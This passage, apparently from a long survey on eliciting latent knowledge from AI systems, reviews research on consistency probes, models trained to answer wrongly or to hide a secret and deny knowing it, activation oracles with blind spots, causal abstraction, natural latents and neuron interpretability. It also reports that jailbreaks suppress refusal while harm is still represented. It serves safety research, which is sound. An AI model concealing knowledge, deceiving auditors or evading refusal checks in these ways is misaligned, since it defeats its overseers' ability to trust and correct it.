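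The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had seen most of the questions in training, so they left it out of the averages. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. Probes trained on correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. CCS does not determine which of its two groups is "true", so the researchers used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

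In another test, several wrongly answered questions came before each new one. This did not affect most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model scored 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. This is evidence of a gap between a model's knowledge and its answers. The test did not check for a difference in concepts, because it used questions such as whether a film review is positive.

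Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The theorem does not show that training would find this probe, or that a linear probe could compute it. To see what happens in practice, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels, all tested on the model Chinchilla, fell to 50% accuracy in judging whether a review was positive. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did the same in many of its runs, and in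 some runs it sorted them perfectly.

They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her view of each one, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

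People can name all the distracting features in these experiments, so the experiments do not involve a foreign ontology either. They are still relevant to the choice between the two reporters. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault does not also believe that it isn't, so a person's beliefs pass the consistency test just as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness, because representing what various people believe helps a model predict human text.

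### Models trained to be wrong when Bob is present

Probes trained on correct labels did well throughout those experiments, but it is unclear whether they still work where nobody can supply labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models on which they could check this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for example, sums are correct except that the first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78.

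The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type of probe identified the truth with an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and one trained on Bob's answers reached 0.53, so the best type recovered about 75% of the difference between them. When the training and test questions did not differ in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. CCS, which is supposed to have the advantage of working without labels, recovered 54% when trained on the easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions.

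Training a probe on Alice's questions doesn't determine whether it learns "the correct answer" or "the answer this model will give", since the two always agree there. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned to detect the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. The middle-layer result is encouraging because those probes could easily have learned to predict the model's answer instead. But people wrote the rules for both Alice and Bob, and the models learned the correct answers from human labels. The experiment tests a gap between what a model knows and what it answers, and assumes that the model and people share the same concepts.

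### Labels that a model makes for itself

A language model can also label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that maximise

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. Training Llama 3 models on the resulting labels worked as well as training them on correct ones, both for checking solutions to arithmetic problems and for recognising common misconceptions. On the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. A model can thus give better answers than its supervisors could have taught it, at least about a category that they share with it.

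Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guesses. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a difference in concepts, since the researchers and the model used "better" differently. Still, a model of this size can presumably tell whether a poem mentions the sun; it just had no way to infer that "better" referred to this.

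Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on less convenient data, along with probes trained on labelled easy questions in the hope that they would carry over to hard ones. In one test, a method had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2.

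When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They suggest that the methods find whatever is most prominent to the model, regardless of the question.

Another test was to recognise malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Only one method's AUC exceeded 0.75. That method, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a smaller one.

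Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably. An earlier fix for CCS, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), adjusts clusters of text pairs to reduce the effect of distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tried it on part of their data, and it did not change their conclusions. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people most need these methods when they have no correct labels to check the results against. The competing categories were again human ones, such as accuracy and political leaning. The tests show that selecting the right concept is hard even when the model has it.

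### Secrets, and models that describe other models

More recent work looks for facts that a model conceals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret.

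When the models faced direct questions, the best techniques let the auditor find the encoded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. These techniques manipulate only the text of the conversation. Techniques that read the internal representation helped less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its representation when it refuses. The secret word was much harder to extract with either kind of technique.

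The researchers also had to mix unrelated conversations into the training data for two of the three kinds of model, because without them the secrets left unrealistically clear traces inside the models. The study tests only the gap between what a model knows and what it answers, and it tests an easy version of that gap because the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for.

*MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which a model's answer was wrong or evasive. The method first locates representations that seem to hold the knowledge, then intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations. The intervention guards against probes that read information the model never uses. But people must have the right answer to classify the model's answer as wrong, so this result too measures a gap between what the model knows and what it answers.

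The nearest practical counterpart to the SmartVault's reporter is an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's internal state. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert numbers from the other model's representation at marked places in the oracle's prompt and add a question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training. An oracle may fail to report a concept that is present in the representation, so the absence of a concept from its answers is weak evidence that the other model lacks it. This work concerns translation more directly than the other experiments do, but the researchers still looked for concepts that have an intended answer in ordinary language.

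*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to get a model to answer as an ideal evaluator would. During training, the model learns from evaluators of varying reliability and is told how reliable each one is. Developers then ask it for answers that would satisfy a perfect evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal in 2022, but objected that the model might simply learn how real evaluators behave at each level of reliability. Its answers could then be badly wrong for a level that no real evaluator had reached. The method also relies on the model already having some idea of what an ideal evaluator would say, which is least certain where the model's concepts differ from people's.

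## Whether there is one correct translation between two sets of concepts

Researchers who study honest reporters assume that a predictor's variables have a correct translation into human words, and many hope that enough correct answers will reveal it. An argument from the philosophy of language casts doubt on this hope, because sentences can stay true even when someone attaches their words to the wrong things.

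### Three objects and five wrong dictionaries

In logic, an *interpretation* assigns an object to each name and, to each predicate, such as "shines", the set of objects it applies to. Suppose a vault contains only a diamond, a robber and a screen. The diamond shines, the screen hides the diamond, and nothing else shines or hides anything. Now suppose we change the interpretation of every word, replacing the diamond with the robber, the robber with the screen, and the screen with the diamond.

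| Word | Intended interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamond" | Diamond | Robber |
| "Robber" | Robber | Screen |
| "Screen" | Screen | Diamond |
| "Shines" | Applies to the diamond | Applies to the robber |
| "Hides" | Holds between screen and diamond | Holds between diamond and robber |

"The diamond shines" is still true, because "diamond" now names the robber and "shines" applies to the robber. "The screen hides the diamond" is also still true, and "the robber shines" is still false. Every sentence built from these words keeps its truth value, because the same rearrangement is applied to both the names and the predicates. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, so five wrong interpretations fit the facts as well as the intended one. With ten objects, there are more than 3.6 million wrong interpretations.

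The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this permutation argument in 1981. *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* (Button) points out that its proof needs so little set theory that an opponent can hardly avoid the argument by rejecting the mathematics. Putnam's earlier paper, *Models and Reality* (1980), used related theorems to argue that neither everything people believe nor everything they observe determines what their words refer to. He applied this to the idea that the brain is a computer with an internal language. The program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, so it is unclear how its symbols come to stand for anything outside.

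Putnam argued against metaphysical realism, according to which even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. He did not conclude that nobody can talk about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma for realists, who must accept either that such a theory might be false or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam thought both options absurd.

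### From words to reporters

Some alignment researchers apply the argument to the reporter in the SmartVault, in four steps:

1. People train the reporter on a finite set of answers, and no other part of the training concerns what the words mean.
2. A reporter that translates needs an interpretation, which assigns each human word to something in the predictor's calculations.
3. Training rewards any interpretation that makes people's answers true.
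4. If one interpretation does this, so do many others, including some that assign "diamond" to the predictor's variable for something else entirely.

Designers could then rule out the human simulator and still get a reporter that uses the wrong translation. An interpretation that reproduces people's mistakes would even have a lower loss than the intended one, as the human simulator would. In the extreme case, the reporter could construct a new interpretation for every question. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in ordinary (first-order) logic is true under some interpretation.

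The permutation itself is less worrying than these conclusions. A reporter with the shifted dictionary organizes its concepts strangely, but it is honest and answers every question correctly, including those people can't judge. To decide whether "shines" applies to the robber, it has to find out whether the diamond shines.

The danger comes from interpretations that fit the training answers but are not complete permutations. If people only ask whether the diamond shines and whether the screen hides it, an interpretation that applies "shines" to both the diamond and the robber gives the right answers but wrongly implies that the robber shines. Unintended concept maps that satisfy a driving rule pose the same difficulty. The first step of the argument is also too strong, because architecture and training procedure favour some interpretations over others, although not necessarily the intended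 one.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test a proposed dictionary more strictly by intervening on the network than by comparing answers. *Causal abstraction* is the theory behind such tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares deep learning models with the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact in complicated ways. An algorithm with a few named steps is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

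Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. One algorithm for this computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", then compares the two. For A, A, B, C, the left pair is equal and the right pair is unequal, so the algorithm's answer is "no". An experimenter runs the network on these items, but replaces the part of its internal state that supposedly stores "left pair equal" with the same part from a run on items whose left pair is unequal. In the algorithm, both pairs would now count as unequal and the answer would change to "yes". The share of such tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

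A network rarely keeps such a variable in one neuron. The experimenter therefore uses an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's numbers into new ones, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. After the swap, the inverse of the map turns them back. The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated this map can be.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

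Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof covers swaps of states that real inputs can produce, as in the example, and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
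- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a sufficiently complicated map identify the input from the internal state and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. The third lets the map turn the altered variables back into a state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual architecture of language models. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

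The theorem only proves that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one, using a reversible neural network. On the task with the two pairs, the most complicated maps reached an accuracy of over 80% even when the network was untrained and had random weights. With linear maps, a trained network appeared to lose the information about the pairs in its third layer. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched the network almost perfectly at every layer. For one algorithm, which copies the first item and computes everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map. They attribute this to the maps still being too simple.

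The next experiment used the Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences about two people. If a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something away, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after full training, although those models never learn the task. The largest model tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

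Given these results, researchers who restrict the map may miss concepts that the network stores in a complicated form, while those who don't can find an algorithm that the network does not use.

### Ways to choose a map

Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, and in the Pythia experiments the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which is not always true. In the Waterbirds experiments, after the background was erased at one layer, only non-linear probes could still detect it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of their results but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

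A more flexible rule is to prefer the simplest map that works. During the training of the largest Pythia model, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that the required complexity reflects something about the model. But the rule requires weighing simplicity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that. Researchers argued for years about the same trade-off for probes without settling it. The rule also assumes that the correct translation is simple. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that translating from a large enough predictor might be more complicated than simulating a person. What counts as simple can also depend on which words one starts with, as the "grue" example showed.

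Requiring correct behaviour under intervention does not by itself single out one translation, since causal abstraction already requires it. Putnam considered a similar reply, that words refer to whatever would explain the observations people could have made. He objected that "could have" would also need an interpretation. This objection is weaker for a network, because researchers can actually intervene on it, but the map still determines which changes to the network count as interventions on "left pair equal".

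Testing the map on new cases is more informative. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. If the map had matched the model's own variable, it should presumably have worked on the new names too. This test is the best practical safeguard considered here, though it assumes that the new cases differ from the old ones in the ways that matter.

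The history of a word might also help to fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Some researchers propose tracking a network's concepts in the same way, from when each first appears in training. Putnam, who helped develop this account of reference, observed that it works only if people can already single out the thing they are naming. Tracking a network's concepts would likewise require someone to recognise each one correctly when it first appears.

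Finally, some interpretations may be better than others because of what the world is like. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1984 that some categories are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. On this view, "diamond" means diamonds, not an arbitrary collection of objects that makes the same sentences true. This reply helps with AI only if a trained model's concepts also tend to match the natural categories.

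### Natural latents

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that many kinds of minds, learning about the same world, will come to use roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites the speed at which children learn words as evidence. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, so it must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell also mention similarities between separately trained networks. Their own contribution is a mathematical condition under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a translation in another's model.

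Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with latent variables, and the two sets of variables may be completely different. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
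- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

The standard example is a container of gas in equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable region gives an accurate estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant regions are approximately independent, so the temperature also mediates between them.

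Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent, and Bob's variables also mediate between X₁ and X₂, then Λ is a function of Bob's variables. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Bob's variables, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if they are constant. Λ is therefore constant once Bob's variables are fixed, which means that Bob's variables determine it.

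No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his explanation, since it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, or he could use X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems also hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first majority. By the theorem, the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

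If this result applies, it limits the damage from an ontological crisis like the one de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent faces. If classical and quantum physics make the same predictions about two regions of gas, and the quantum theory's variables fully explain the connection between the regions, then those variables must still determine the temperature.

### Where the guarantee stops

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and let X₂ be a report of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of toss and report can occur, so the only quantity that each variable determines with certainty is a constant. The two variables are still correlated given a constant, so it fails the mediation condition. The toss itself satisfies mediation, but the report leaves 0.47 bits of the toss's original 1 bit of uncertainty.

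The conditions can also pick out a concept other than the one people care about. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras in the SmartVault. If nobody can tamper with the cameras, each picture shows whether the diamond is there, so "the diamond is there" is redundant. If a thief can fool both cameras at once, neither picture determines whether the diamond is there. Each still determines whether the cameras show a diamond, so the guarantee may cover that concept instead. Designers could choose other parts of the world for X₁ and X₂, but they would need to know which parts reveal the theft.

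Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it does not limit how complicated the translation is or give a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and a follower of Putnam would ask what fixes that agreement. For a person and a network that receive the same photographs, the shared input is a reasonable answer. The answer is less clear for parts of the world that neither observes directly.

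Wentworth and Lorell expect that minds will often converge on natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. They offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

### Whether a narrow set of facts is enough

Some alignment researchers argue that no algorithm can take a predictor and people's correct answers to easy factual questions and produce a reporter that is both safe and useful. A safe reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". A useful reporter correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

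They imagine adding the newly answered cases to the easy ones, training another predictor and running the algorithm again. Since the algorithm never wrongly answers "yes", the process can continue. If a suitable predictor can always be found, the process stops only when every case has been answered correctly, including those where people would have to revise their concepts. But such revisions depend on people's purposes, as when deciding whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. The training answers were all plain facts, so it is unclear how the algorithm would have learned about those purposes.

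One objection is that repetition cannot create information. If two possible worlds agree on all the easy answers but differ on a new case, a safe reporter must say "no" to that case in both. The reporter can therefore never go beyond what the original answers and the algorithm's built-in assumptions allow. The proponents reply that they present the repetition as an absurd consequence, not a practical method. They also note that nobody knows how much information the easy answers contain.

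The safety requirement is also unrealistically strict. If each new answer had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand answers were all right would be only 37%, so the process would soon start training on its own mistakes.

The most damaging objection is to the argument's starting assumption that the question has a definite answer in every case under consideration. A case that forces people to revise their concept may have no definite answer until they revise it, so the assumption excludes the cases that are supposed to require knowledge of human values. A reporter could answer "unclear" in those cases, and the vault's AI could choose only plans that leave the diamond clearly safe.

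The proponents answer that a reporter needs to know about people's values to recognise which cases are unclear. Suppose a plan would turn an object into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. This would be harmless to a diamond, but a dog would starve because its body could no longer digest ordinary food, even though its organs would look healthy. A reporter trained on easy questions about healthy dogs would have to know that this change matters, while moving or turning the dog does not. The example supports the conclusion that the easy answers must be supplemented from another source, which is weaker than the conclusion that the task is impossible. Even the proponents, who say they have no formal proof, accept that people could study a model part by part and decide how to extend their concepts.

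The structure of the world could be one such source if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, but there may be several natural concepts where people have one word. Until the nineteenth century, mineralogists did not know that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that before then, some process turned the jadeite in a vault into nephrite, and the owner asked whether the jade was still there. "Yes" would be correct in the owner's terms but would hide a change the owner might care about.

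One proposal is for the reporter to answer under several possible refinements of the human concept and add a warning if the answers differ. The owner would then learn that something had happened to the jade that the word could not express. But if a predictor's ontology went far beyond ours, most answers might come with this warning, and people would have to either reject the plans involved or approve them without understanding what they do.

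## How far the categories of people and current models agree

Researchers can test the natural abstraction hypothesis by comparing existing models with each other and with people. The two comparisons can give different results, because two networks could agree on categories that no person uses.

### Photographs and captions

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested this on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They used a language model to make a matching list for its caption, then counted the items on both lists. The score is the average share of items in common, which would be about 0.01 for random lists.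 More capable language models scored higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, show that this score depends heavily on the size of the collection. For one pair of models it was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures, so the two lists shared between one and two items on average. With 15 million pictures it fell to 0.008, or about one shared item for every twelve pictures. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

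In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other cars. In a large one, the image model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten items, the score stayed stable at every collection size. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

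Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. They compared how far apart the models placed pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Across the whole collection, agreement between image and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between two image models. Within single classes, it was 77–85%. If the models differed mainly in the details, we would expect less agreement within classes than across the collection.

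Researchers also dispute whether more capable models agree more. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models when capability is measured by a test of reasoning or knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with an image model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. But they too compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns broad categories.

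Some of the agreement among language models may come from their shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Shared architecture is less likely to explain agreement between image and language models, which do not receive the same input.

### Moving a concept from one model to another

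Similar representations can affect models' outputs differently, so Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the effects. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's representation that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so unlike the complicated maps in the previous section, it cannot do much of the computation itself. Between language models, rotations worked 92% as well for steering as the best unrestricted linear maps.

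The researchers also fitted a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, which learned only from text, to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. They fitted it on 1,446 words that did not include "elephant" or "dog". They then took Llama's direction from "dog" to "elephant", rotated it, and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

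Qwen was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted a rotation to nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. A rotated word direction typically raised the score of the right class above almost all the rest.

The rotation worked for words that were not used to fit it, which is stronger evidence of a shared concept than a match on familiar cases. The complicated maps that Sutter and colleagues tested did badly when the names changed. But every concept in these experiments has an English name, and the classifiers learned their classes from labels that people chose, so the results do not show whether models also agree on categories that people have no word for.

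### Typical and untypical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The researchers first grouped the items by how similarly each model represented them, then compared the groups with people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 with their fixed word representations and about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

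The models did worse at ranking items within a category by typicality. For most of them, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This matters for rules because disputes about a rule usually concern atypical cases. For example, a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night is a less typical pedestrian than a man on a crosswalk.

However, the low correlations come from the fixed word representations, which the model has not yet processed in context. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used the models' predictions instead. For each category, the study put the examples that Italian speakers named most and least readily into the sentence "X is a type of Y" and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. The models did well compared with earlier studies, but worse on categories for which people had named many examples. The paper's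 explanation is that no single example stands out for people in those categories either. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore reflect a weak human preference.

Image and language models may agree with people on finer distinctions than the typicality ratings suggest. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the two kinds of model converge on similar subtle distinctions, and that these match human judgments.

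### Neurons with one main job

A *neuron* in a network is a unit that computes a single number from its inputs. Many researchers had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts, so nobody could understand a model by examining its neurons one at a time. One well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread such examples, and that most of the apparent mixtures grew out of a single concept during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

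Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately because they can have different functions. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these half-neurons had one main function and 7% had two related ones. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, although it used an older model and weaker tools.

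In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues, including Tigges and Kowal, tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them, and a second model used only a description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages the neuron responded to from random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

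Other researchers are less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Even if every neuron is readable, a model may use too many for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in most of one model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word-piece rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

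### Where a readable neuron draws the line

A neuron with a clear description may not draw the boundary a rule needs. Cammarata now interprets the InceptionV1 neuron as detecting a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Anyone can understand "V shape", but it is no use for a rule about only cats or only cars, since it applies to both.

The boundary also depends on how strong a response must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Engineers using this neuron to enforce a rule about the *Titanic* would have to choose a cut-off, which the neuron's description would not specify. Tigges and colleagues found that strong responses are easier to describe than weak ones. If borderline cases produce weak responses, the descriptions will be least reliable in the cases where engineers most need them.

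The 95% figure does not settle this, because random text contains few borderline cases. A description such as "weapons" easily separates a passage about bombs from one about gardening, but separating an offer to sell a gun from a museum's label for one is harder. Probes for harmful requests failed on similar cases, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Shone and Dunlap give an example of a neuron whose single function spans two subjects. It makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to write "John", both in answers about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel. A security team that used this neuron to detect hacking would also flag answers about the Gospel's author.

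A model's size can affect how finely it divides the world. Cammarata trained versions of the image model that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. A team that wants to write a rule about ambulances may find a suitable neuron in a large model but not in a small one.

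Neurons make moderately good detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons for detecting harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

A model may have a concept close to the human one but act on a different concept. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. When the researchers pushed a model's representation along the direction for harm, the model judged harmless requests as harmful. Pushing along the direction for refusal made it refuse, but mostly left its judgment of the request unchanged.

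Some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A probe trained to predict refusals would miss these attacks, although a probe for harm might catch them. Engineers who use refusals as labels for "harmful" therefore risk training a probe to detect the wrong concept.

Models may also divide harm into different parts than people do. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained a set of limits on a model's representation, using examples with no label other than "safe" or "unsafe". Each limit has the form

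φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

where f is a list of features computed from the representation, φₖ is a list of weights and ξₖ is a threshold. A text counts as safe only if it stays within every limit. Geometrically, the limits are the flat sides, or facets, of a region that contains the safe texts.

Labels of this kind don't determine how to divide up the unsafe texts. Suppose f consists of two numbers, one for violence and one for fraud, and the training data contain a harmless text at (0, 0), a violent one at (1, 0) and a fraudulent one at (0, 1). The single limit "violence + fraud ≤ 0.5" classifies all three correctly, and so do the limits "violence ≤ 0.5" and "fraud ≤ 0.5" used together. But a text at (0.4, 0.4) exceeds the single limit and satisfies the other two.

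Chen and colleagues report that their facets specialised in different notions of safety. They added a step that encourages each text to activate only a few features, partly to stop one facet from responding to unrelated things. But nothing in the training ties a facet to one entry in a company's list of prohibited content. Before loosening a facet that limits violent language, for example, engineers would have to check what else it excludes.

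### Insecure code and hostile answers

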